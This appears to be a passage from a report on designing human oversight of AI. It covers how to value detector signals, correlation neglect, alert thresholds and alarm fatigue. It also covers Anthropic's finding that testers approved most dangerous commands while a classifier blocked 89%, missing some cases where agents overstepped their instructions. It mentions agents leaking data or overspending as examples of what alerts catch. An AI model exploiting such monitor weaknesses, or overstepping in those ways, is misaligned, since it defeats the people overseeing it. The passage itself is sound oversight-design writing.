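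### A worked example with two detectors

Suppose that 5% of an AI system's outputs are bad, and that letting a bad output through causes a loss of 100, while stopping a good one causes a loss of 10. A loss is a payoff with its sign reversed. Without any signal, the overseer should let everything through, because the average loss per output is then 0.05 × 100 = 5, compared with 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 if she stops everything.

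Detector A flags 80% of bad outputs and 10% of sound ones. If she stops whatever A flags, her expected loss is 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 = 1 from missed bad outputs and 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.95 from needless stops, for a total of 1.95. Detector C flags 60% of bad outputs and 5% of sound ones, and the same calculation gives a total of 2.475. On its own, A has an information value of 3.05 and C has one of 2.53.

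Now suppose she has both signals, and their errors are independent given whether an output is bad. Among bad outputs, for example, C is as likely to catch those A misses as those A catches. The table shows the results for 1,000 outputs.

| Flagged by | Bad outputs | Sound outputs | Cost of letting them through | Cost of stopping them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 24 | 4.75 | 2,400 | 47.5 |
| A only | 16 | 90.25 | 1,600 | 902.5 |
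| C only | 6 | 42.75 | 600 | 427.5 |
| Neither | 4 | 812.25 | 400 | 8,122.5 |

Stopping has the lower loss in the first three rows, and letting through has the lower loss in the last. These lower losses add up to 1,777.5, or 1.78 per output. An overseer who already stops exactly what A flags makes decisions that contain the same information as A, so C's complementary value for her is 1.95 − 1.78 = 0.17, about a fifteenth of C's value alone. All of the 0.17 comes from the third row, the outputs that only C flags, because those are the only outputs on which C changes her decision.

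A designer who chose the second detector by its accuracy would choose an exact copy of A over C. The copy would have a higher standalone value, 3.05, but would add nothing once A is in use.

The results change if the loss from a miss is 1,000. Letting everything through would then lose 50 per output, so the best policy without signals is to stop everything, which loses 9.5 per output. Letting an output through is now better only if fewer than about one in a hundred outputs like it are bad. About one in 87 of the outputs that A clears is bad, and about one in 46 of those that C clears, so an overseer with only one of these detectors would still stop everything. Among outputs that both clear, only one in 204 is bad. An overseer with both detectors can let those through, which cuts the loss to 5.38 per output.

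| Signals available | Loss if a miss costs 100 | Loss if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9.5 |
| A | 1.95 | 9.5 |
| C | 2.475 | 9.5 |
| A and an exact copy of A | 1.95 | 9.5 |
| A and C | 1.78 | 5.38 |

When the loss from a miss is 100, C is valuable alone but nearly worthless beside A. Raising that loss to 1,000 reverses the pattern, making C worth 4.12 beside A and nothing alone. So a signal's worth depends on the risk profile and on the other signals the overseer sees, and a vendor's accuracy figures aren't enough to decide whether to display it.

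Even the ranking of A and C depends on the costs. If a miss cost only 30, C would be the better single detector, with a loss of 1.08 against 1.25 for A, because its lower false alarm rate would matter more. Where people disagree about costs, Guo and colleagues suggest checking whether one signal beats another under every possible payoff function, a relation called a Blackwell ordering. If it holds, the designer can choose the signal without agreement on costs. A and C have no such ordering, so whoever chooses between them has to decide how bad a miss is.

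The expensive-miss case also shows the risk of testing signals one at a time. A team that tried A, found no benefit, removed it and then tried C would reject both. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, gives an extreme example with two coin flips, where the state is whether the coins differ. One coin alone gives no information about the state, but both together reveal it. Similarly, in software oversight, a record of the approved version of a model and a record of the version now running may each look normal, while comparing them shows that someone deployed the wrong one.

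To value such signals, the paper uses the Shapley value, a game theory method that averages what a signal adds to every combination of the others. When the penalty for a miss is 100, C scores 1.35, halfway between 2.53 and 0.17. The average shares credit fairly among signals, but it could mislead someone deciding whether to add C to a screen that already shows A, because C would add only 0.17 there.

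In the same case, an overseer's decisions can be a poor proxy for what she knows. When a miss carries a loss of 1,000, an overseer who sees A stops every output whatever A shows, so her decisions contain no information about A. An analyst who measured C against those decisions alone would find a complementary value of zero, although adding C to the overseer's screen would reduce the loss by 4.12 per output. The analyst can avoid this error by including both the overseer's decisions and the signals already on her screen in the baseline. Asking the overseer for a probability would also help, because her estimate could change with A's reading even when her decision did not.

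### Estimating the value from past cases

In practice nobody knows the true hit rates and base rates, so Guo and colleagues estimate the complementary value from records. Each record holds the signal's reading, what the overseer decided and what later turned out to be true. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict the true state from the signal and the overseer's decision together.
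2. Train another model to predict it from the overseer's decision alone.
3. For every case, take each model's probabilities and choose the decision with the best expected payoff.
4. Score both sets of decisions against the truth, and average the difference.

The average is the estimated complementary value. The method works for complicated signals such as images or written reports, because a predictive model can find what similar cases have in common even if no two are identical. The analyst has to test the models on cases they were not trained on, because the models may have learned patterns that exist only in the training records.

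The models' probabilities also have to be well calibrated. For example, about 20% of the outputs that a model rates as 20% likely to be bad should be bad. Poor calibration can push the estimate below the value under the best decision rules that the models' outputs allow. Guo and colleagues prove that this shortfall is at most twice the average calibration error multiplied by the range of the payoffs. This guarantee is weak when misses carry a large penalty. In the two-detector example, payoffs range over 100 points, so a calibration error of one percentage point allows a shortfall of up to 2 points, more than ten times C's complementary value beside A. The actual shortfall may be far smaller, but the bound is too loose to show that C is worth having.

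The choice of model also affects the estimate. When the researchers estimated the information value of a set of chest X-rays with three common kinds of model, they got 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108. An analyst who finds a small difference between two signals should check whether it also appears with other kinds of model.

Records of the truth are harder to get than they may seem, because they must be independent of the overseer's decisions. For a radiologist reading CT scans, the analyst could use a later scan, a blood test or a second expert who hasn't seen her report. Radiology societies recommend using the radiologist's final report to track a CT tool's accuracy, but it can't show what a signal adds to her decisions. If her report counts as the truth, her decisions predict the truth perfectly, and every signal appears to add nothing.

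### Three tests of the measure

Guo and colleagues tested whether complementary value predicts how much people benefit from an AI's advice. They recruited 421 people in the US through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and asked each to estimate the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa. Participants saw six features of each house. The researchers had relabelled two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and altered their scales, so people could make little sense of them. Participants then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their estimate.

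Half the design varied whether the AI model used all six features, including the two disguised ones, or only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the six-feature model's inputs so that both models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. In the same percentage terms, the complementary value was 4.61% for the six-feature model and 2.00% for the four-feature model.

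The other half varied the display. Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw how much each feature had raised or lowered it, calculated with a common explanation method called SHAP. A third group saw the SHAP figures with highlights on the features that gave the model information missing from people's own estimates. The researchers identified those features using estimates they had collected from other people beforehand. The table shows how much the AI's help reduced participants' average error, in percentage points.

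| Display | Six-feature model (high complementary value) | Four-feature model (low complementary value) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| Prediction and SHAP | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| Prediction, SHAP and highlights | 6.94 | 5.31 |

The paper concludes that the model with more complementary information helped people more. Across the three displays, this six-feature model averaged 6.24 points and the four-feature model 5.96, but the researchers' significance test gave a p-value of 0.555, so chance could easily explain the gap. The four-feature model did slightly better in the two displays without highlights, and the six-feature model had a clear advantage only when the display highlighted its extra information. The results support the narrower conclusion that a signal can contain a lot of new information and still not help until the display makes that information easy to find. The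 experiment was a proof of concept with non-expert participants and an information gap that the researchers created.

A reanalysis of older data in the same paper has similar results. In that dataset, 1,088 people made judgements in four tasks, before and after seeing an AI's confidence. The AI's complementary value was highest for art, followed by sarcasm, census data and cities. People also improved most on art and second most on sarcasm, but they improved two and a half times as much on cities as on census data, the reverse of what the measure predicts. In all four tasks, the actual improvement was between about an eighth and just over a third of the complementary value. The measure is therefore a rough guide to where people have room to improve, but it predicts poorly how much they will improve.

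The chest X-ray analysis used hospital records from Boston. The state was whether a patient had a heart problem, which blood tests established independently of the radiologists. The researchers trained five image models to predict the test results and compared them with radiologists' reports on the same X-rays. On a set of 12,229 images, every model supplied at least 20% of the total available information value beyond what the reports contained. The reports also added information to every model, so neither source could replace the other. One model, VisionTransformer, beat the other four under every payoff function the researchers tried, which makes it the best choice of signal regardless of how heavily a missed heart problem is penalized.

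The analysis may overstate how much new information a radiologist would get from the models. The researchers used software to reduce each report to a list of findings marked positive, negative or uncertain, so the analysis treated anything else the radiologist wrote or noticed as information she lacked. The radiologists were also writing general descriptions of the X-rays and had not been asked to predict a blood test result.

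For the deepfake analysis, Guo and colleagues used an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine, then saw an AI's prediction and could change their minds. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total available information value, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's prediction, their judgements contained only about 30%, although copying the AI would have raised this to about 65%.

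The researchers also checked what seven visible features of the videos could add. Knowing whether a face flickered could add much more to people's judgements than to the AI's, so the AI was already using this clue and people were mostly missing it. Showing people the AI's prediction barely changed this. An overseer in their position might gain more from a warning that the face flickers than from another display of the AI's verdict, but the researchers had only existing data and could not test such a warning.

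### When ideal use is the wrong assumption

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, tested more directly whether theoretical value leads to better decisions. They trained a language model to point out findings in a text that an existing recommendation had missed, using complementary value as the reward. They then asked 232 people to judge whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. Everyone saw the conversation and a recommendation based on the views of one demographic group. The correct answer was the majority view of a much larger group.

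With no additional information, participants were right 49.8% of the time. When they were shown a separate model's prediction, which had the highest theoretical information value of anything in the study, their accuracy was 48.2%. Showing them the findings selected by the trained language model raised accuracy to 60.9%.

The researchers had calculated the theoretical values for an ideal decision-maker who knew only the recommendation. This person would gain from both signals, and slightly more from the prediction than from the findings. An ideal decision-maker who had also read the conversation would gain from neither, because both signals were drawn from its text. Real people could see the conversation and still gained 11 percentage points from the findings, but the prediction did not help them. A designer who could show only one signal and relied on the measure alone would have picked the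 prediction. It helps to treat the complementary value as the most a signal could add to an ideal overseer's decisions, and to test separately how actual overseers use it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also use a signal so badly that they would be better off without it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) splits the benefit of an AI's advice into two parts. The first is its marginal value, or how much it would add to what the person knows if they used it ideally. The second is a penalty for how far their actual use departs from that ideal. The advice does harm if the penalty is larger than the marginal value.

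Their main example is correlation neglect, the tendency to treat overlapping sources as if they were independent. Earlier experiments have found it in how people form beliefs and make financial decisions. A radiologist who sees a bright patch on a scan may treat the CT tool's flag as a second reason to suspect a bleed, even when the tool is reacting to the same patch.

Amin and colleagues model the person and the AI as drawing on a common pool of clues. The overlap coefficient is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. In their model, a person who neglects correlation still benefits from any AI advice if the overlap is below one half. Above one half, weak advice makes the person's judgements worse, and the AI helps only once it reaches a certain level of capability, which rises with the overlap.

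The model measures the strength of each source by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. Suppose the person's background knowledge and their own observations each have a precision of 1, and the AI's signal has a precision of 0.4 and an overlap of 70%. Without the signal, the person has an expected squared error of 0.500. Using the signal ideally would reduce the error to 0.489, but treating it as independent would raise the error to 0.514. The signal would need twice the precision, 0.8, for a person who treats it as independent to do as well as they would without it.

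The same thing can happen with detectors. When the loss from a miss is 1,000, an overseer with only detector A should stop every output. Suppose the designer adds a copy of A, perhaps another vendor's product built on the same underlying model, and the overseer assumes the two are independent. When both clear an output, she thinks the chance that it is bad is about one in 386, but it is really one in 87, the same as with A alone. She starts letting these outputs through, and her average loss rises from 9.5 to 10.95, which is worse than with no detectors at all. If the loss from a miss is 100, her mistake does no harm, because she would have let those outputs through anyway.

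Overlap can also make people intervene too readily. In an example by Amin and colleagues, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and the doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A patient with one flag has a 6.5% chance of having the disease, and a patient with two independent flags has an 83.1% chance. If both flags are based on the same evidence, the chance is still 6.5%, but the doctor may treat the patient as if it were 83.1%.

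Larger panels of AI systems make the illusion stronger. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) includes simulations of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong together about five times in 100 million. With a correlation of 0.2 between the advisers, they are all wrong about once in 2,000 cases, and with a correlation of 0.5, about 15 times in 1,000. These panels are simulated, but the bleed detectors that Fang and colleagues trained had the same weakness.

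It is less certain how strongly real overseers neglect correlation. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extended the model to yes-or-no decisions and applied it to ChatBench, an experiment in which crowd workers answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with help from either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The help raised accuracy from 61% to 82%, but workers gave the AI's evidence only a little over a quarter of the weight they should have. Workers with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, while GPT-4o alone was right 88.4%.

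The ChatBench data ruled out complete correlation neglect, but they could not show how much of the overlap workers allowed for. Only about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's overlapped with the workers' own. A radiologist and a CT tool look at the same scan, so their overlap is probably much higher, which makes ChatBench a poor guide to how she would handle it.

Distrust and double-counting can offset each other. If the overseer who sees A and its copy gave each half its proper weight, she would count the evidence once and go back to stopping everything. Kong and colleagues conclude that raising people's trust in an AI to its "correct" level can reduce accuracy when the AI is weak and redundant. They recommend withholding the AI's signal in that situation, showing it when the person and the AI do better together, and leaving the decision to the AI when it does better alone. The last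 recommendation doesn't apply to oversight, because the AI can't be left to check itself. A designer can more safely adopt their advice to reduce the overlap, for example by choosing a monitor that uses different data, or by labelling two signals that share a source so the overseer knows to count them once.

### The cost of attention and the shortage of failures

Information value doesn't account for the time and concentration it takes to look at a signal. In the two-detector example with a miss at 100, C saves 0.17 per output when A is already in use, which is less than 2% of the loss from one needless stop. If the time and concentration needed to check C's result are worth more than that to the overseer, she is better off without it. The designer may be able to keep the benefit without the extra effort by having the software combine both detectors into one light, because the best rule with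 both is to stop an output if either flags it. The overseer then makes the same decisions with one thing to look at. However, she can no longer see which detector raised the flag, which would matter if she knew from experience that one of them often mistakes calcifications for blood.

Another way to save attention is to show a signal only in cases where it would make a difference. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) models an algorithm that chooses which features of each case to reveal. If people also draw conclusions from why the algorithm chose those features, the best way to choose them becomes more complicated and may confuse people who take what they see at face value. A radiologist who sees an image-quality warning on some scans may reasonably assume that the other scans are fine. Unless the software makes that assumption true, the absence of a warning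 will mislead her.

The need for labelled outcomes is harder to avoid. All of C's value beside A comes from the outputs that only C flags, and in 1,000 outputs six of those are bad. A sample could easily contain four by chance, and then stopping the outputs that only C flags would appear to do more harm than good, making C look worthless. If one output in 10,000 were bad instead of one in 20, the hospital would have to check about 500,000 outputs to expect the same six cases.

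Methods that learn from data may drop rare signals. *ComplLLM* filters out findings that occur too rarely for a reliable estimate, and acknowledges that this can discard rare findings that matter to experts. A signal that has never coincided with a recorded failure will get an estimated value of zero, even if it is the only warning of a disaster that hasn't happened yet. For such failures, a designer can still do the two-detector calculation with assumed hit rates, base rates and costs, and see how far those assumptions would have to change before the signal stopped being worth showing. The assumptions have to come from people who understand how the system could fail, and an STPA collects that kind of knowledge.

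## Setting alerts for different levels of risk

After choosing a signal to show, the designer has to decide how strong the evidence of a failure must be before the software interrupts the overseer. If alerts are triggered by weak evidence, she will spend her time checking sound outputs and may stop taking alerts seriously, but an alert that waits until a failure is almost certain will miss many failures. The best setting depends on how common failures are, how much harm each kind of mistake does and how people respond to alerts.

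### Sensitivity and the response criterion

Signal detection theory treats the evidence in each case as a single number, such as the suspicion score that monitoring software gives to an AI agent's action. Bad actions tend to score higher than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap, so no cut-off separates them perfectly. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy uses two quantities to describe a detector. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average scores of bad and sound actions, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion is the score above which the detector raises an alarm.

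Moving the criterion trades misses against false alarms without making a detector any better at telling bad cases from sound ones. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* that the designers of sonar software that looks for underwater mines set a low criterion to reduce the risk of missing a mine. Operators then have to deal with many false alarms.

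To set the criterion, a designer can use the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a score is among bad cases than among sound ones. If p is the base rate of failures, average costs are lowest when the software alerts whenever

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The harm of a miss is how much worse it is to let a failure through than to catch it, and the harm of a false alarm is how much worse it is to flag a sound case than to leave it alone. An alert is worthwhile if the odds that a case is bad, given its score, are higher than the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. The formula follows from this rule because those odds equal the likelihood ratio multiplied by p / (1 − p).

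The best threshold for an alert is higher when failures are rare and lower when missing one would do serious harm. Landy points out that airport baggage screeners face both conditions, because bombs are extremely rare and missing one would be disastrous. He also cites evidence that people set the threshold poorly when what they are looking for is very rare or very common.

Langer and colleagues define an overseer's sensitivity as how well she detects errors, and her response bias as her tendency to report one given the evidence she perceives. If a hospital finds that its radiologists let too many wrong outputs through, it needs to know which of the two is responsible. Telling them to report anything doubtful changes their bias, so they will catch more errors but also reject more correct outputs. To improve their sensitivity, the hospital would have to change something else, such as their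 training or the time they have for each scan.

The theory also works for unfair outputs, but Langer and colleagues note that someone first has to choose a standard of fairness. One overseer of a hiring system might want men and women to have equal chances of an interview, while another might want the system's ratings to be equally accurate for both. They may look at the same results and disagree about whether anything is wrong, so nobody can count the overseers' hits and misses until the organisation chooses a standard.

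### Why most alerts about rare failures are false

Suppose an organisation's AI agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are bad. Its monitoring software flags 95% of the bad actions and 2% of the sound ones. On an average day it flags 9.5 of the 10 bad actions and about 200 of the 9,990 sound ones, so the overseer gets about 209 alerts, of which 9 or 10 are real. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that point to a real failure, is about 4.5%:

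positive predictive value = (p × hit rate) / (p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate)

The Würzburg CT tool had slightly worse hit and false alarm rates, yet about three in four of its flags were real, because more than one scan in ten showed a bleed. To work out what share of alerts will be real, a buyer therefore needs to know how common failures are in its own work, as well as the vendor's hit and false alarm rates. For half of the agent alerts to be real, the software's false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

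Alerts with a positive predictive value of 4.5% can still be useful. A flagged action is about 45 times as likely to be bad as an average one, and the overseer can find nearly all the bad actions by checking 209 instead of 10,000. Whether that is a good use of her time depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the scores follow the bell curves that the standard theory assumes, the software has a sensitivity of 3.7, and its threshold is the best one when a miss is about 470 times as bad as a false alarm. The table shows how the best threshold for the same software changes with this ratio.

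| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Bad actions flagged, out of 10 | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.5 | 39 | 18% |
| 470 | 9.5 | 200 | 4.5% |
| 5,000 | 9.9 | 786 | 1.2% |

Every alert threshold implies a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, even if nobody made that judgement deliberately. A team that can't agree on how bad a miss is can start from the current threshold and ask whether it would accept 470 false alarms to prevent one more miss.

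### Setting the threshold for the alarm and the overseer together

The calculation so far uses a fixed cost for each false alarm and treats every flagged failure as caught. In practice, a person has to check each alert. At five minutes each, 209 alerts would take more than 17 hours.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the alarm and the person as two detectors whose errors partly overlap. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the alarm on its own the best balance of hits and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold isn't best for the alarm and the person together, and that adjusting it to the person's workload can improve their joint performance considerably.

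In the agent example, suppose the overseer has time to check 60 alerts a day and always recognises a bad action when she checks it. With 209 alerts that all look the same, she can check fewer than a third of them, so she catches about 2.7 bad actions. If the designer raises the threshold to the one in the table's first row, the software flags fewer bad actions, but she gets only about 48 alerts, checks them all and catches 8.5, about three times as many as before. A larger team with time for 800 checks a day would do best with the lowest threshold in the table, because it could catch 9.9.

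The best threshold also depends on how much weight people give to an alarm. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, most studies find that people follow alarm systems less than they should, and the person and the alarm together are often less sensitive than the alarm alone. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes one likely reason. Earlier research suggests that people become more willing to report a problem after an alarm and less willing after an all-clear, but they adjust too little in both directions.

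### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

An alarm's errors take up time and change how people respond to it afterwards. Psychologists distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when it is silent. Ideally, false alarms would reduce only compliance, and missed problems would reduce only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a difficult gauge for system failures, which occurred in half of the 80 scored trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The students knew whether their alarm was unreliable and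 which kind of error it made.

The group whose alarm missed some failures responded to every correct alarm and watched the gauge closely, catching 95% of the failures the alarm missed. The group with false alarms accepted about a third of them, and their sensitivity to failures was 2.04, compared with 2.61 for the group with missed failures and 3.03 for the group with no alarm. They also tracked the target worse than the group with the perfect alarm, even when their alarm was silent. They could safely have ignored the gauge during those periods because their alarm never missed a failure, but the false alarms had apparently made them distrust its silence too.

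On average, the two groups with faulty alarms did worse on both tasks than the group with no alarm. The study is only a rough guide to AI oversight, because each group had about eight people and the alarms were wrong in 40% of trials. Other experiments have had different results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that people ignored warning sounds whether or not the warnings were fairly reliable. It also cites a driving study in which false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system suffered less when it missed a critical event. So designers need to observe how far a particular group of overseers complies with an alarm, because they can't predict this from its error rates alone.

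### Alarms that show how likely a failure is

The software in the agent example scores every action but shows the overseer only whether the score passed the threshold. A graded alarm, which researchers call a likelihood alarm system, also shows how strong the evidence is. If the designer splits the 209 alerts at the higher threshold into two grades, about 48 are strong, and 18% of those are real. The other 160 or so are weak, and only one of them is real on an average day. An overseer with time for 60 checks would start with the strong alerts and catch 8.6 bad actions, compared with 2.7 when all the alerts looked alike.

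The experimental evidence is encouraging but mixed. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* cites research in which alarms with three stages, including the all-clear, reduced some of the problems people have with ordinary on-off alarms. *Do We Really Need More Stages?* attributes the benefit to people responding differently to each stage and getting better at telling true alerts from false ones. It also explains that a fourth stage might not help because people may simplify the task by treating two of the stages alike.

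In a dissertation on alerts for detecting conflicts, Colcombe found that when the alerts had a lower threshold and more false alarms, people did worse on the task they were doing at the same time. Adding a likelihood stage didn't make up for this. Sounds quickly drew attention to the alert, but the other task suffered. If weak and strong alerts make the same sound, a weak one interrupts the overseer before she can see that it is weak. It is therefore better to put weak alerts in a silent list that she can read when she has time.

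Alerts with several levels need to show likelihood and severity separately. If one colour scale combines the two, an agent that has probably renamed a file and one that has possibly leaked customer records may both appear in amber, although they call for different responses.

### Rare failures and the cost of vigilance

Overseers tend to miss a larger share of failures as failures become rarer. This is partly because, under the formula for the threshold, they need stronger evidence when the base rate falls. A radiologist who finds that the CT tool is nearly always right will reasonably want more evidence before she overrules it, and so will miss a larger share of its errors. If a miss is harmful enough, she should keep her threshold low anyway, but from months of correct outputs she learns about the base rate and almost nothing about the harm a miss would do.

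*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught more of an automated system's failures when the system was less reliable, although they still did worse than people working without it. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, reports that people find it hard to tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones, especially as AI systems become more advanced, and that human involvement tends to make AI-based decisions less accurate overall. The article draws on a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues about highly reliable decision support.

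The article describes a hypothetical AI that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors who diagnose 80% correctly. If the diagnosis is a simple yes or no and their errors are independent, the AI and a doctor will disagree about 26 patients in 100. The AI will be right in 18 of those cases and the doctor in 8. A doctor who overrules the AI whenever they disagree will therefore be wrong in more than two-thirds of those cases. To improve on the AI, she needs some other evidence about which disagreements are its mistakes.

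How an aid presents its warnings can also affect how many rare problems people miss. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* tested software that marks suspicious areas on breast images. People relied too heavily on the marks, but presenting the marks differently reduced the share of cancers people missed from 32% to 21% without increasing false alarms.

Long stretches of uneventful watching also wear down attention, and Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets can make this worse by rewarding people who accept AI outputs quickly. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who treat vigilance as effort that an organisation has to pay for. They find that the pay needed for consistent checking rises sharply as AI errors become rarer.

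Suppose checking an output takes a reviewer effort worth €1, and the organisation discovers a skipped check only when an error gets through, in which case it withholds the reviewer's pay for that output. If one output in 20 is wrong, skipping the check carries a 5% risk of losing the pay, so the organisation has to offer at least €20 per output to make checking worthwhile. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, it has to offer at least €1,000. No organisation would pay that much for routine checks, so it would have to verify the work another way or accept that people will skip some checks.

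Bastani and Cachon observe that an organisation might prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged, but that would rarely make sense for safety. If the error rate rose from one in 1,000 to one in 20, overseers would have to catch 98% of the errors to match the more reliable system with nobody checking it. Bastani and Cachon's recommendation to use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others is more useful, because people can then concentrate on the cases where it is likely to fail.

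### Approval prompts for AI agents

An approval prompt is the most intrusive kind of alert, because the AI agent stops until someone answers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before every command or change to a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About half of command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

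A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect overseer who rejects only dangerous commands will approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, but comparing the two rates doesn't prove it either, because a user can reject a plan that is safe but unhelpful.

A better test is to insert a command known to be dangerous and see who stops it. Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, an AI model that checks each command before it runs,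 blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions.

The classifier stopped 937 commands. Requiring the testers' approval as well would have stopped only six more, so the prompts would have added almost nothing in this study. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in a test environment where a bad command couldn't damage anything of theirs. Developers may read more carefully when their own work is at risk. The classifier also did worse on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, missing 17% of them. Anthropic says that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

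The classifier applies Sorkin and Woods's argument to two pieces of software. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents it wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. Its threshold would be a poor one for a filter working alone, but a slower second stage re-examines everything the first one flags and cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.4%. The second stage also lets through some dangerous actions that the first had flagged, so the share missed in the 52 real cases rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after both.

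Anthropic has also made each false alarm less disruptive. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a wrong block usually leads to just one more attempt and nobody has to answer a prompt. The software calls in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. Under the formula, less disruptive false alarms justify a lower threshold, so the designer can block more doubtful actions than if each block interrupted a developer.

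Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. That review is more likely to be useful if prompts are rare, since the testers did worst after answering dozens of them.

### Alert levels in aviation and industry

Pilots and plant operators had to deal with too many alarms long before AI agents existed. US and European certification rules for large aircraft sort cockpit alerts by how soon the crew has to respond:

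| Level | What the crew has to do | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice it immediately and respond immediately | Red |
| Caution | Notice it immediately and respond soon afterwards | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Be aware of it, and perhaps respond later | Any colour except red or green |

Aircraft warnings and cautions have to reach the crew through at least two senses, for example with a light and a sound. Many aircraft also hold back less urgent alerts during take-off and landing, when a distraction could be more dangerous than the fault.

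A warning could mean that an AI agent is sending customer data to an unknown address. A caution could mean that the monitoring software has stopped receiving an agent's logs. Nothing may be wrong yet, but the overseer can no longer tell. An advisory could mean that an agent is taking longer than usual over its tasks. Sorting alerts by how quickly they need a response works well for a busy overseer, because she can see from the alert's level whether she has to stop what she is doing.

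Process plants such as refineries use similar priorities and also limit the total number of alarms. The two main references are ISA 18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of companies that operate industrial plants. ISA 18.2 defines an alarm as a sign of a fault or abnormal condition that requires a timely response from the operator. Information that requires no action may belong in a log or on a display instead. Before adding an alarm, engineers record its likely cause, what happens if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how much time the operator has. They then set its priority based on the consequences and the time available.

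ISA 18.2 lists an average of about six alarms an hour per operator as likely to be acceptable, and about 12 as the most an operator can manage. EEMUA 191 similarly lists fewer than one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable in normal operation, and more than one a minute as unacceptable. Both suggest giving roughly 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, since a high priority doesn't help operators decide what to handle first if most alarms have it.

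Average alarm rates can hide the worst moments, because one fault may set off dozens of alarms. ISA 18.2 therefore defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes and recommends that floods take up less than 1% of the time. In the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms.

By these limits, 209 alerts a day would be manageable if they were spread evenly over 24 hours, at about nine an hour. One person handling them all in an eight-hour shift would get 26 an hour, more than twice the maximum. Even the lower limits may be too high for AI oversight. They come from experience with plant operators, who can often respond to an alarm with a known action, whereas an overseer may have to read through an agent's work before she knows whether anything is wrong. At ten minutes per alert, six alerts an hour would leave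 no time for anything else.

### Choosing between approval, interruption, review and report

A designer can tell an overseer about a possible failure in four main ways. The choice depends on how severe the harm could be, how quickly it would happen and whether anyone could undo it.

| Form | When it fits | Example with an AI agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the action | The harm would be severe and permanent, and the action can wait | Deleting a company's only copy of its customer database | People approve out of habit if the software asks too often |
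| Interrupting alert | Serious harm is developing, and someone can still limit it | An agent's spending on cloud computers has risen tenfold in an hour | The overseer has to stop other work |
| Queue for later review | Someone can undo the action, but each case needs judgement | Changes to a program whose earlier versions are saved | The queue may grow faster than people can clear it |
| Periodic report | Each case does little harm, or the problem is visible only over many cases | Users are redoing a growing share of the agent's work | The harm continues until the next report |

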